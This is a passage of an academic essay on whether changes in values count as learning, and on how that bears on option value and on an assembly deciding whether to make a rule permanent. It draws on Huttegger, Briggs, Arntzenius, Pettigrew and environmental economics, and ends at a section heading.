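I. J. Good starts with a person who learns and shows that her decisions do not get worse. In the talk *Learning Experiences, Expected Inaccuracy, and the Value of Knowledge*, the philosopher Simon Huttegger (2014) worked in the other direction. He proposed as a postulate that a genuine learning experience cannot lead someone to make foreseeably worse decisions than she could have made before it, and he derived Reflection from that postulate. This approach can characterise learning when nobody can say what the person learned.

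A bet shows why the postulate leads to the conditional form. Suppose you think today that A has only a 60 per cent chance of being true if you later become certain of it. If you do become certain, someone will offer you a ticket that costs 0.80 and pays 1 if A is true. You would buy it, expecting to gain 0.20. Today you expect that purchase to lose 0.20, so you would do better to refuse in advance. A similar bet can be constructed whenever your credence in A, given that you will later have credence x, differs from x. If learning must never lead to foreseeably worse choices in any decision, that conditional credence must equal x.

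In *Reflection*, a chapter of his book on rational learning, Huttegger (2017) also derives the same principle from the requirement that learning should bring credences closer to the truth in expectation. He also discusses the older argument, which relies on a "Dutch book", a set of bets that a person would accept at different times and that together guarantee her a loss.

### How random drift passes a test for learning

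In the running example, the assembly has a credence of 0.6 that its rule is right. Suppose its opinion will drift independently of the truth, so that the later assembly has a 0.6 probability of being certain the rule is right and a 0.4 probability of being certain it is wrong. The table compares this drift with perfect discovery.

| | Perfect discovery | Random drift |
|---|---|---|
| Rule right, later assembly certain it is right | 0.60 | 0.36 |
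| Rule right, later assembly certain it is wrong | 0 | 0.24 |
| Rule wrong, later assembly certain it is right | 0 | 0.24 |
| Rule wrong, later assembly certain it is wrong | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Average later credence in the rule | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Today's credence, given later certainty for the rule | 1 | 0.6 |
| Today's credence, given later certainty against it | 0 | 0.6 |

Drift passes the expectation test because 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. But it fails the conditional test because today's assembly should stay at 0.6 whichever verdict it supposes its successors will reach.

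The step in Skyrms's proof that requires the conditional form makes a large difference here. The later assembly values its choice at 10 if it favours the rule and 0 if it doesn't, which averages 6 in both columns. By the present standard, the drifting assembly's choices are worth only 1.2, less than the 2 from making the rule permanent, so drift also fails Huttegger's decision test.

The direction of a change in moral opinion can be unpredictable even if the change isn't learning, as when a coin toss settles it. It is safer to infer that a predictable change is not entirely learning. If the assembly's credence is 0.6 and it expects its successors' credence to average 0.3, it can't consistently regard the whole expected change as learning. If it thinks good reasons will move its successors, it should lower its own credence now. Otherwise, it should attribute at least part of the change to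 something other than learning.

*Superconditioning* (Huttegger 2024) shows how weak the expectation test is. One can represent a shift of opinion as conditioning on some proposition, even one the person has no words for, exactly when her current probabilities are some weighted average of the possible later ones. This condition has the same form as the expectation test but doesn't require her to have beliefs about her own future credences.

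The result extends an older theorem by Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell about a single change of opinion. When there are finitely many possibilities, the theorem requires only that anything given zero probability before the change still has zero probability after it. Almost any single change of moral view can therefore be represented afterwards as conditioning. But an assembly that gave a moral position zero credence could not model its successors' adoption of that position as learning, however good their reasons.

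Random drift also meets Huttegger's condition if we consider only the probabilities that the rule is right or wrong. Today those probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, and later they will be either 1 and 0 or 0 and 1. Weighting the two later possibilities by 0.6 and 0.4 gives an average equal to today's probabilities, as it would for a perfect oracle.

The difference appears only if the model also describes the later assembly's opinion. Today's assembly gives a probability of 0.24 to the combination in which the rule is right and the later assembly is certain the rule is wrong. If the later assembly knows its own opinion, it will give that combination a probability of zero whichever opinion it reaches, so the weighted average of its possible probabilities is zero, not 0.24. Huttegger proves more generally that if later people are certain of their own opinions, the averaging condition in a model that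 includes those opinions implies the conditional form.

He also extends the theorem to two sets of possible later opinions. Both sets can be represented as the result of conditioning today's probabilities only if those probabilities are a weighted average of the opinions in each set. As an example of induced change, suppose today's credence in a permanent rule is 0.6. People who grow up under that rule would end up with a credence of 0.8 or 1 in it, and people who grow up under a revisable rule would end up at 0 or 1. No weighted average of 0.8 and 1 equals 0.6, so the change of opinion under the permanent rule could not be learning from today's starting point.

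Huttegger treats his condition as necessary but not sufficient for rational learning, because the propositions in the representation may be mathematical artefacts with no evidence behind them. In his example, each of two possible later opinions assigns a probability of 0.9 to the other being the one the person holds. Both opinions are clearly flawed, yet any prior that is an average of the two meets the condition.

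### When later opinion deserves no deference

Many philosophers have described cases in which a person should not follow her expected later opinion. In *Distorted Reflection*, Briggs (2009) sorts these cases into six types and tests the conditional form against them.

In an example from David Christensen, a drug called LSQ makes people 99 per cent confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. If you know that you will take it, Reflection requires you to be that confident now. In William Talbott's example, you are eating spaghetti and know that you will later forget this dinner and remember only that you have spaghetti one night in ten. That is no reason to lower your confidence that you are eating it now to 10 per cent.

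Patrick Maher's example is closer to ordinary persuasion. You are 90 per cent sure that your friend Persi, a magician, knows how a fair coin landed, but he is so eloquent that you will be certain of whatever he reports. If he says heads, there is a 90 per cent chance that he knows and a further 5 per cent chance that he guessed correctly. So your present credence in heads, given that he will convince you of it, should be 0.95, not 1.

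Briggs keeps Reflection for people who are certain that they will condition and that their evidence will be true. Everyone else should correct for the errors they expect:

P(A | later credence in A will be r) = r − D

Here D is the amount by which the person expects r to exceed the credence that her later evidence would support. For Persi's report of heads, D is 0.05. In the drift example, D is 0.4 if the later assembly's credence in the rule is 1 and −0.6 if it is 0, so the corrected credence is 0.6 in both cases. Weighted by their probabilities, the two errors average 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0, so the expectation test doesn't detect them.

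Errors can also cancel within a single value of r. Suppose a later credence of 0.9 is equally likely to come from overreacting to evidence that supports 0.8 or underreacting to evidence that supports 1. D is then zero and the conditional form holds, but only through what Briggs calls a "lucky evidential coincidence". This is enough for an option-value calculation, because Skyrms's proof requires only that the condition hold, whatever the explanation. The later people would still make better decisions if they used their evidence fully.

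Briggs's example of a change in epistemic standards is the most useful for thinking about moral education. An agnostic is considering a doctorate at William James University, where all the professors are voluntarists about belief, and expects to be a theist by the end. If she thinks the university will ruin her standards, her later belief gives her no reason to believe now. If she thinks it will teach her to recognise a kind of evidence she has been missing, she should defer to her later belief. If she expects some of each, she might defer in part. An assembly that expects a new school curriculum to change people's moral views has the same three options, and the formula doesn't determine which is right.

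Luc Bovens offered a version of the following case as a counterexample to Reflection. A scientist at a small university thinks she has made a major discovery, but knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt their discoveries within a few months, with good reason. Briggs accepts deference here, replying that if the scientist really expects to respond well to true and unmisleading evidence, she should take the expected doubts into account now. The moral equivalent would be a movement that is very sure of its programme but knows that similar movements usually had good reasons to abandon theirs.

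Van Fraassen defended Reflection without such qualifications, arguing that anyone who violates it is open to a Dutch book. According to Briggs, this argument confuses incoherence with self-doubt. A person who fails to condition is incoherent over time, but one who violates Reflection merely suspects that she will fail to condition, and she may be right. She loses money on the bets against her given her actual beliefs, but would make money on them in some possible situations in which her beliefs were different. So an assembly can refuse to treat its successors as experts without being irrational. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, likewise reserves van Fraassen's principle for learning and other favourable changes, and adds a backward-looking principle for unfavourable changes such as forgetting.

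Even the conditional test checks only whether someone's expectations are consistent with a change being learning. An assembly that mistakenly places complete trust in its successors will pass, because its credence that the rule is right, given their approval, will be 1. To apply the test well, the assembly needs an independent view of how closely their approval will track whether the rule is right.

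### From beliefs to desires

So far the tests have been applied to credences. If people's values are beliefs about what is good, the same tests apply to them directly. But many changes in values look more like changes in what people want, and it is not obvious that desires obey the same principles.

In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) proposes a principle for desires called Desire Reflection, based on the idea that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decisions. Evidential decision theory values an act by how good the news of having done it would be, while causal decision theory values it by its expected effects. Arntzenius argues that standard evidential decision theory violates Desire Reflection and that standard causal decision theory does not.

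In *Desire Reflection*, Schwarz makes the argument with a small version of Newcomb's problem. Mary can take an opaque box, or take it together with a transparent box containing $1. A predictor who is right 90 per cent of the time has put $10 in the opaque box if and only if he expected her to take it alone. According to evidential decision theory, taking one box is worth 0.9 × $10 = $9, and taking both is worth 0.9 × $1 + 0.1 × $11 = $2, so Mary prefers to take one. Later, having forgotten what she did, she sees what was in the opaque box. Whether it held $10 or nothing, she will hope that she took both boxes, because she would then have got $1 more. She can foresee this wish before she chooses.

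Arntzenius uses the expectation form, which requires today's desire for something to equal the expected later desire for it. Mary violates this requirement. If she is fairly sure she will take one box, her desire for having taken both is $2 today, but her expected later desire for it is about $10.

Schwarz replies that sensible people violate it too. For example, Mary can buy a lottery ticket for $1 with a 50 per cent chance of winning $1,000. If she doesn't buy one, an administrative error still gives her a 0.0001 chance of winning. Later, when she has forgotten whether she bought a ticket, she learns whether she won. Whether she won or lost, she will hope that she didn't buy a ticket, because she would then have saved the dollar. She should obviously buy one anyway, even though she knows in advance that she will hope she didn't.

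He therefore rejects the expectation form for desires and keeps the conditional form. To suppose that her later desire for not having bought will be $1,000 is to suppose that she wins, and winning without a ticket is worth $1,000 to her today as well. For beliefs, the conditional form implies the expectation form because credence in a claim is an average of the credences in it given each possibility, weighted by how likely each possibility is, whereas desirability in this sense doesn't average this way.

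A causal decision theorist can answer that when Mary learns she won, she should infer that she almost certainly had a ticket and would almost certainly have won nothing without it, so she has no reason to regret buying it. She wishes she hadn't bought it only because the example measures her later desires by news value. The example therefore doesn't refute Arntzenius's defence of causal decision theory. But if desires are news values, a foreseeable wish to have acted differently is poor evidence of a bad choice, and an assembly should not simply aim for the average of what it expects people to want later.

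Good's theorem also depends on the decision theory, and Skyrms shows that it fails on the evidential view. Suppose the predictor offers a free look inside the opaque box and remains just as accurate about people who accept. An evidential decision theorist will refuse, because he would take both boxes whatever he saw, and taking both is evidence that the opaque box is empty. Looking would teach him something true, yet by his own standard it would lead to a foreseeably worse decision. Huttegger's test therefore separates learning from other changes only for people whose decision theory makes free information worth having.

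The conditional form of Desire Reflection is also limited, because it can show that a person's desires have followed her information but not that a new basic value is an improvement. Schwarz defends it only for desires that change in response to evidence, and excludes changes from what he calls knocks on the head. He derives it from Reflection for beliefs by treating a later desire as the desire the person already has today, on the supposition that she gets the evidence. If her basic values change, for whatever reason, that equivalence no longer holds.

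Reflection also requires the question to stay the same. A reader of Schwarz's post pointed out that a runner who faces high hurdles today and low ones tomorrow will believe tomorrow that the hurdles on the track are easy to clear, but that is no reason to believe it today. Schwarz agreed that Reflection makes no sense for claims whose truth can change in the meantime. If a later assembly rejects the rule because the country has changed, it need not disagree with today's assembly about anything.

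### Whether desire is a belief about the good

The tests for belief could be extended to desire if desires depended on beliefs about what is good. According to the desire-as-belief thesis, a rational person desires something exactly as much as she believes it to be good. Every rational change of desire would then match a change of belief, and one could test that change of belief instead. David Lewis argued in 1988 and 1996 that the thesis conflicts with Bayesian decision theory.

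Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015), reconstruct Lewis's simplest argument against the desire-as-belief thesis. They measure desires on a scale from 0 to 1, and let A be the claim that the assembly adopts the rule and Å the claim that this would be good. The thesis requires a citizen's desire for A to equal her credence in Å. Lewis also assumes Invariance, the condition that how much she desires A does not depend on how likely she thinks A is, or on whether she already knows it is true. Together these imply that learning A must leave her credence in Å unchanged, so A and Å must be independent. But some other things she could learn would make them dependent.

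Suppose her credence is 0.5 in A and 0.6 in Å, and the two are independent. She then learns that at least one of them is true. This rules out the case in which both are false, which had a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Her credence in Å rises to 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75, and by the thesis her desire for A rises to 0.75 too. But her credence in Å given A is still 0.6. If she then learned that the assembly had adopted the rule, her desire for A would have to fall from 0.75 to 0.6, which would violate Invariance.

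In *Desire Beyond Belief* (2004), Alan Hájek and Philip Pettit replied that Lewis's argument treats Å, the proposition that A is good, as fixed. On several metaethical views, what "good" picks out depends partly on the speaker's state of mind. Her belief that A is good may then concern different propositions before and after she learns something, so Lewis's contradiction need not arise.

Bradley and Stefánsson reject Invariance, which Lewis's argument assumes, because it contradicts the decision theory he used. In that theory, developed by Richard Jeffrey, the desirability of a claim is usually understood as its value as news. If someone is already certain of a claim, it is no news to her. So as her credence in A approaches 1, the desirability of A must approach the fixed desirability of a tautology.

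This doesn't rescue the simple thesis, because Bradley and Stefánsson refute every version that allows only two levels of goodness. They instead defend Desire-as-Expectation, which ties rational desires to how much goodness a person expects when there can be many levels. This thesis is consistent with Bayesian decision theory provided that the contents of propositions about value are not fixed. They add that neither thesis requires moral realism, because a subjectivist can read "good" as "satisfies my considered desires".

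The assembly's way of valuing its rule resembles Desire-as-Expectation, since it averages how good the rule would be on each moral view. But both replies to Lewis make the tests for learning harder to use. Reflection compares earlier and later credences in the same proposition. If "the rule is good" expresses one proposition for today's assembly and another for its successors, the successors' certainty concerns a different claim from the one to which today's assembly gives 0.6. Comparing the credences would then require translating between the two claims, and part of the apparent change of opinion could be a change in what the sentence means.

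A person may also have no definite level of desire to compare. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) explains that Isaac Levi developed a formal model in 1990 for people who have not reconciled all their values, perhaps because they have to decide before they have time to do so, or because the values are deeply incommensurable. Reflection could settle such a conflict without changing the person's credence in any proposition. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem does not generalise to people with imprecise beliefs or desires under the plausible existing decision theories for them, so we cannot use the theorem to conclude that such people gain from information in general.

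## Drift in tastes where nothing is discovered

A change in values can be a reason to keep a choice open even if it involves no learning. A traveller might pack two books because she doesn't know which she will feel like reading, without thinking that her mood next week will be wiser than her mood today. Economists have put a value on this kind of flexibility since the 1960s. In their models, later tastes count because the people who have them will live with the result, whether or not those tastes are truer than earlier ones.

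### Weisbrod's uncertain visitor

In 1964 Burton Weisbrod considered people who might or might not want to use something later, such as a national park. In *A Time-Sequenced Approach to the Analysis of Option Value*, Graham-Tomasi (1985) frames the question as whether such a person will pay more than the expected value of her future use to keep the option of visiting. Her option price is the most she would pay whether or not she ends up visiting. Her expected surplus is the money value she would get from visiting, averaged over her possible futures. Weisbrod's option value is the option price minus the expected surplus.

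Suppose Anna has an even chance of coming to like wilderness. Access to a park will be worth $100 to her if she does and nothing if she doesn't, so her expected surplus is $50. If a dollar will matter three times as much to her in the future where she likes wilderness, she will pay up to $75 for access today, because a net gain of $25 in that future, counted three times, balances a loss of $75 in the other. If a dollar will instead matter three times as much in the future where she doesn't like wilderness, she will pay only up to $25. Her option value is therefore $25 in the first case and −$25 in the second.

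Maler and Fisher (2006), in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, show that in general one person's option value, the gap between her option price and her expected surplus, depends on her aversion to risk and on how her surplus varies with the value she places on extra wealth. Graham-Tomasi thinks the sign of option value is of "dubious theoretical interest", since the option price is the right measure of welfare. He grants that knowing the sign would be useful in practice, because surveys that elicit option prices are expensive. If analysts knew that option value was always positive, they could approve any project that passed a test based on expected surplus alone.

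The calculation scores each of Anna's futures by the taste she has in it, which is the later standard. It requires no view about whether people who love wilderness see something that others miss, but it needs a common scale for comparing how much a dollar matters to Anna under each taste.

### Kreps's menus

David Kreps approached flexibility without prices in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979). He considered how a person ranks menus, meaning sets of options from which she will choose later, and imposed two main conditions. A menu is never worse than a smaller menu it contains. And if adding certain options to a menu brings no benefit, adding them to a larger version of that menu brings none either. Kreps proved that, when the options are finite in number, anyone who meets these conditions ranks menus as if by the formula

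V(menu) = Σₛ max u(x, s)

where s is a possible future taste, u(x, s) is the value of option x under that taste, and "max" picks the best option on the menu.

In the running example, suppose s now stands for what later people will like. The menu with both the rule and its repeal is worth 6 and the menu with only the rule is worth 2, as under perfect learning. The formula is the same for someone who expects to find out which option is better and for someone who only expects her tastes to change. So a preference for flexibility is not evidence that people expect to learn anything.

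Kreps's condition that a larger menu is never worse also excludes people who distrust their later tastes. A smoker who keeps no cigarettes in the house prefers the smaller menu, as does an assembly that wants to bind its successors. Kreps's formula cannot represent this preference, whatever future tastes are put into it.

### Conserving a resource for people with other tastes

Beltratti, Chichilnisky and Heal (1998), in *Uncertain Future Preferences and Conservation*, apply the later standard to whole generations. Their planner has a fixed stock of a resource, such as oil, that consumption permanently depletes. People get utility u(c) from consuming at rate c, with diminishing returns, and the planner discounts future utility at a constant rate. At some unknown date, tastes change once and for all. With probability q, the utility of any level of consumption is multiplied by 1 + α, and otherwise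 by 1 − β. The planner cannot affect when or how tastes change.

The average multiplier is

Γ = q(1 + α) + (1 − q)(1 − β)

If Γ = 1, the planner should use up the resource exactly as if tastes would never change. Let W(S) be the most utility that a remaining stock S could yield at today's tastes. Multiplying all utilities by the same number doesn't change the best way to use the stock, so after the change the stock is worth either (1 + α)W(S) or (1 − β)W(S). The average is ΓW(S), which equals W(S) when Γ = 1, just as it would under unchanging tastes. If the planner knows the date of the change but not its direction, initial consumption should be lower than under unchanging tastes when Γ is above 1 and higher when Γ is below 1.

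Beltratti and colleagues conclude that the possibility of later generations caring more about the environment gives us a motive to conserve only if we expect them to care more on average. A 1992 Columbia University discussion paper, *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets*, had been more encouraging for conservationists. It concluded that option values from uncertain future preferences can be "powerful motives for conservation" and that under certain conditions they amount to a lower discount rate.

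The result for oil depends on a special feature of the model. People with either taste would use the remaining stock in the same way, so flexibility adds no value. Quasi-option value is zero for the same reason when one use of the land is best whatever the planner learns. The assembly would be in this position if later people were sure to like its rule and the only uncertainty were how much, because they would keep the rule either way.

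In a second version of the model, people also value the stock itself, as they might value a standing forest, and the change in tastes multiplies only that part of their utility. Tastes now affect what people should do, because those who care more about the forest should keep more of it. Before the change, the planner should let the forest shrink to a size between what people with the weaker taste and people with the stronger taste would keep. That size may be larger or smaller than under unchanging tastes, and it is smaller if there is little chance that people will come to care more.

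The authors suspect, but don't prove, that the option of consuming the forest later encourages conservation in this version. Their equations support this when the multipliers average 1. If tastes strengthen, the value of an extra hectare, beyond what people with unchanging tastes would keep, is multiplied by 1 + α. If tastes weaken, its value falls by less than the multiplier 1 − β implies, because people can cut some of the forest and use the timber. The hectare is therefore worth more on average than under unchanging tastes, and the planner should keep more forest. So uncertainty about tastes can justify conservation even if people will not care more about the forest on average, provided that the best decision depends on what their tastes turn out to be.

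The chapter also allows the change to be read as either a change of taste from one generation to the next or the discovery that some part of the environment has medical uses. The mathematics is the same for both because the planner has already agreed to score each future by the valuation people will have then. Maler and Fisher likewise describe a decision-maker who improves her information about "true future preferences". Both works treat later preferences as facts to learn, as Fisher and Hanemann did in their pollution model.

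### The running example under drift

Under random drift, the later assembly keeps the rule with probability 0.6 whether the rule is right or wrong. Being able to revise the rule is then worth 1.2 by the present standard and 6 by the later one.

| | Present standard | Later standard |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent now | 2 | 2 |
| Revisable, perfect discovery | 6 | 6 |
| Revisable, random drift | 1.2 | 6 |

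Drift is as good a reason for flexibility as discovery when judged by the later standard. Quasi-option value is 1.2 − 2 = −0.8 when judged by the present standard, although the option-value model appeared to rule out negative values. The model's proof assumed that the later decider would choose by the first decider's standard. Such a decider would keep the rule, for a value of 2, because the shift in opinion has no bearing on whether the rule is right. An assembly whose values have drifted has a 0.4 chance of repealing the rule, which is worth 2 in expectation, so the expected loss is 0.8.

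The more confident the present assembly is in the rule, the more it expects to lose from arbitrary repeal and the less it expects to gain from discovery. If its credence in the rule were 0.9, the rule's expected value would be 8. A 0.4 chance of arbitrary repeal would reduce that by 3.2, while perfect discovery would add 1. At a credence of 0.5, the rule's expected value would be zero, so arbitrary repeal would not reduce it and discovery would add 5.

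On the later standard, the gain depends on how strongly later people feel. The −10 now measures how much those who turn against the rule dislike it, which need not match the −10 that today's assembly assigns to a wrong rule. If their dislike were only −2, a permanent rule would be worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 2 = 5.2, and revisability would add 0.8. This is Anna's problem again, since someone has to put the feelings of people with different tastes on one scale.

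### Whose values should count

The later standard is hard to object to when something is good only because someone enjoys it. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) discusses Erik, whose pension scheme offers him a trip to a theme park at ninety if he pays an extra £50 now. Erik would love the trip today but probably won't at ninety, so he shouldn't judge it by how much he would enjoy it now. Pettigrew explains that Erik values pleasure at both ages, and only what gives him pleasure changes.

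Another argument is based on fairness. Beltratti and colleagues point out that most of the benefits and costs of decisions about climate, species and nuclear waste will fall on future generations, whose valuations should therefore be central. Pettigrew argues that if I decide on behalf of a group using my own beliefs, after taking everyone else's into account, nobody can accuse me of unfairness, because we all wanted to get at the truth. But if I use my own values, the others can complain that I have ignored theirs. A later assembly that has to live under a permanent rule could make the same complaint.

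The assembly may reply that it never meant its 0.6 as a forecast of approval. Suppose the rule forbids torturing prisoners, and people later become less bothered by torture for no good reason. If today's assembly thinks torture would be wrong however anyone felt about it, this change gives it no reason to think the rule is worth less. The later standard could count the prisoners' own strong feelings, but it would still weigh them against everyone else's satisfaction.

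Even for personal projects, the later standard can be too narrow. Pettigrew imagines Chinara, who will badly want to have written a novel the whole time she is writing it but will stop caring once it is finished. She won't want the novel when she has it, so it counts for nothing if each moment is scored by her values at that moment. Yet it seems reasonable for her to write it. People often work for things they care about now, even though they or others will care less about them when the work is done.

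The present standard can also give weight to later attitudes. Today's assembly might think it bad in itself to subject people to a rule they reject. Suppose it subtracts 2 from the value of any outcome where that happens. A permanent rule has a 0.4 chance of leading to such an outcome, so the value of permanence falls from 2 to 1.2, which equals the value of revisability under drift. An assembly that cares enough about self-government to subtract more than 2 should keep the rule revisable even if it is certain that its successors will learn nothing. Its reason is then a moral view about imposing rules on people, which it could hold about some rules and not others.

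### The objectivist way out

One could also avoid choosing between the standards by denying that values ever simply drift. Pettigrew calls one such view the One True Utility Solution, and says that Ralph Wedgwood defends something like it. On this view, there is a single correct measure of how valuable everything is, and what a person values at any time is her best estimate of it. Every change in her values is then a change in her beliefs about value, and the question becomes how much weight to give her later beliefs.

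At twenty, Effie is indifferent between joining the army and remaining a civilian. She thinks a soldier's life is equally likely to be worth 9 or 1, while civilian life is worth 5 either way. By thirty she will be 90 per cent confident in one of the two figures for a soldier's life, but she can't predict which. She will then value that life at either 8.2 or 1.8, which average to 5, its value to her today. Because her expectations satisfy Reflection, her present valuation already allows for her later views.

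Fernando is a harder case. He can sign an irrevocable agreement to give a tenth of his pension to effective charities, but he knows that in retirement he will prefer to give the money to his children. Because he can foresee the direction of the change, his credences violate Reflection. The objectivist can say that Fernando's later view will be irrational, and that he should ignore it and sign. His partner Franklin can't dismiss his own later view this way. Franklin now prefers health charities to educational ones, expects to prefer educational ones when he retires, and thinks that both views and the change between them are reasonable. For an objectivist, Franklin's later view is like the opinion of a colleague who has the same evidence. He might defer to it, compromise with it or keep his current view, depending on how reliable a guide to the truth he thinks it is. He should then act on the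 credences he ends up with.

Pettigrew finds this solution attractively simple but rejects it. He accepts some objective facts about value, for instance that the destruction of the world would be worse than a scratch on his finger, but he thinks objectivism requires far too many of them. Because the solution depends on a single true utility function, there would have to be a fact about whether studying particle physics is better than playing in a band, and about exactly how much better.

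This objection is weaker against the assembly than against someone choosing a career. The assembly can think there is a fact about whether torture is wrong without thinking there is one about choosing between physics and a band. For a rule about something like torture, it can treat its successors' opinions as possible evidence, as Franklin treats his own later view. Random drift is then no evidence, and revisability is worth 1.2. The objection is stronger against the numbers. If the assembly means its values of +10 for a right rule and −10 for a wrong one as estimates of something objective, there has to be a fact about how much each matters as well as about which is right.

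### Averaging the standards

Pettigrew's own proposal is to treat a person's past, present and future selves as members of a group. The self who makes the decision is like the chief executive of a company, who acts for the whole organisation during her term of office. That self should use her current beliefs, since these already take account of what her other selves believe, but she should average everyone's utilities. An option a is worth

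Σₛ P(s, supposing a) × Σᵢ αₛᵢ × Uₛᵢ(a)

where P gives her current credences, and a state s specifies both what the world is like and what she will value at each time. Uₛᵢ(a) is the utility that her self at time i, in state s, assigns to the outcome of a. The weights αₛᵢ add up to 1.

Pettigrew designed this method for a single person, but we can apply it to successive assemblies by giving the present assembly three quarters of the weight and the later one a quarter. The present assembly scores the rule by whether it is right, and the later one by whether its members like it. We leave out past assemblies, though Pettigrew would allow them some weight. Under random drift, the four possible cases have the following results.

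| Case | Probability | Revisable | Permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule right, later people like it | 0.36 | +10 | +10 |
| Rule right, later people dislike it | 0.24 | 0 | +5 |
| Rule wrong, later people like it | 0.24 | −5 | −5 |
| Rule wrong, later people dislike it | 0.16 | 0 | −10 |
| Expected value | | 2.4 | 2 |

Repealing a right rule that later people dislike gives up 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 5, while repealing a wrong rule they dislike avoids what both assemblies agree is a loss of 10. Weighted by probability, the expected loss from repeal is 1.2 and the expected gain is 1.6, so revisability is better by 0.4. With these utilities, it is better whenever the later assembly has more than a sixth of the weight.

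That threshold is low partly because the example assumes that later people dislike the rule as intensely as today's assembly fears a wrong one. If their dislike were −2 instead of −10, permanence would be worth 2.8 and revisability still 2.4, so the assembly should entrench the rule. Pettigrew devotes a chapter to whether we can compare utilities between different selves. A reader who doubts that we can will not get a definite answer from the average, whatever the weights.

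He also answers an objection, which he attributes to Hild, that the ranking of options can depend on how finely we describe their outcomes. In his example, a prospective parent is deciding whether to adopt a girl called Sophie, and the parent's values will change as he learns whether she is an introvert. Adopting is worth 2 if the description of the outcome omits her personality and 0 if it includes it, while not adopting is worth 1 either way. The 0 seems to be a slip in the 2018 draft. It relies on a one-third chance that the parent becomes certain about Sophie's personality and is wrong, although the draft assumes that he updates on evidence by conditioning. With probabilities that match the parent's later credences, adopting is worth 2 on both descriptions.

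The general objection still holds, because people's values can vary with facts they haven't learned. For instance, a later assembly might come to dislike a rule most in the cases where it is doing harm that nobody has noticed. Averaging over its members' beliefs would then give a different result from averaging over the actual facts. Pettigrew replies that we should describe outcomes in enough detail to include everything any past, present or possible future self cares about. That may be feasible for a person choosing whether to adopt a child, but an assembly would have to list everything its successors might care about, and some of those concerns may not have occurred to anyone yet.

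The biggest difficulty is how to set the weights. Pettigrew suggests they should reflect how closely two selves are connected, for example by shared memories, shared values or sacrifices one made for the other. For an assembly, this means that successors whose values drift further have less of a claim to be heard. Burri (2022), in her *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, points out that the only rational constraint on the weights is that they add up to one. The theory alone therefore doesn't settle whether Fernando should sign the agreement, since some weights justify signing and others justify refusing.

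Burri doesn't think closeness fills the gap. In the published book, Fernando will want to spend the money in retirement on portraits of himself and his pets, and closeness to his present self favours signing it over to charity now. Burri imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and knows she will prefer charity later. In her case, closeness favours the portraits, but it seems at least reasonable to give her later values more weight because they are morally better.

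Burri notes that the theory can allow for this, since Pettigrew doesn't claim to have listed every consideration that bears on the weights. But Fernanda would have to judge now which of her values are better. If she already believes charity is the better use of the money, her present moral view supports signing, and she hardly needs to give weight to her later self's values. If she doesn't believe it, she needs some reason to think her later self will have noticed something she has missed, and then the change she expects is no longer just drift.

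## When the choice itself changes later values

In the models of drift, tastes change in the same way whatever anyone decides. An assembly that writes a constitution can't assume this, because people will grow up under what it writes. The assembly's choice may affect what they learn, for instance if nobody can tell how a rule works until a country has lived under it. The choice may also affect the values by which they judge the rule. Economists have amended the option-value model to handle the effect on learning, but the effect on values is much harder to handle.

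### Learning by acting

Fisher and Hanemann call learning dependent when development itself produces the information. In 1984 Freeman, and separately Miller and Lad, pointed out that the usual case for waiting doesn't carry over to dependent learning. Fisher and Hanemann agree that the case for some development is stronger if a planner can learn only by developing. How much to develop depends on how quickly information accumulates as the developed area grows. Freeman assumed that even the smallest development reveals everything. On that assumption, the planner should either clear a token patch and wait for the result or develop the whole tract at once.

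*Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty* (Attanasi and Montesano, 2010) assumes a more gradual process. The planner learns the truth before the second decision with probability q + λd, where q is the chance that the information arrives even without development, d is the share of the land developed now, and λ is the most that development can add to that chance. Attanasi and Montesano call the gain from information that arrives anyway "waiting value" and the further gain from being able to learn by developing "testing value".

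Suppose q and λ are both 0.5, and the land has an even chance of proving worth preserving. Preserving all of it costs 0.3 in lost income now. Later it brings a gain of 1 if the land is worth preserving and a loss of more than 1 if it isn't, so a planner who learns nothing will develop whatever is left. If the planner can't learn from development, preserving everything brings an expected gain of 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25, which is less than the cost, so the planner should develop it all. If the planner can learn from development, the best plan is to develop 60 per cent. The chance of learning rises to 0.8, and the remaining 40 per cent brings 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.16 at a cost of 0.12. The planner gains 0.04 and keeps 40 per cent of the land that would otherwise have been developed.

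The opposite can also happen. If preserving everything costs only 0.1, a planner who can't learn by developing should preserve all the land, for a value of 0.15. A planner who can learn that way should develop a fifth of it, for a value of 0.16.

Attanasi and Montesano say that the testing value always rises with q, so outside research and learning by doing complement each other. Their formulas support this only where testing saves land. When testing uses up a fifth of the land, lowering q from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the testing value from 0.01 to about 0.02. The 2011 version of their paper makes the narrower claim.

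The testing value is never negative, for much the same reason that quasi-option value isn't. Dependent learning drops only the assumption that information arrives regardless of the choice made. It keeps the model's other assumptions about the standard of evaluation, the updating and the later choice.

Suppose, in the running example, that debate alone has a 0.5 chance of showing whether the rule is right, and that trying the rule out in revisable form raises this to 0.8. Revisability is worth 6 with perfect learning and 2 with no learning, so it is worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 2 = 4 with debate alone and 5.2 with the trial. The assembly should run the trial unless it expects living under the rule during the trial to do more than 1.2 of harm. People might learn just as much from a permanent rule, but they could not use what they learned to change it.

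A trial may change people's values as well as reveal them. In *The Value of Endogenous above Exogenous Information in Irreversible Environmental Decisions* (2011), Attanasi and Montesano describe a plan to build a holiday village on unspoilt land, without knowing how much local people value the landscape. Researchers can interview residents, but the more the developer builds, the faster this becomes known. This treats the residents' preferences as a fact that the building reveals. After ten years beside a resort, though, some residents may depend on the income and others may have stopped missing the view. A survey taken then would partly measure values that the village had produced.

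### Preferences that adapt to what is available

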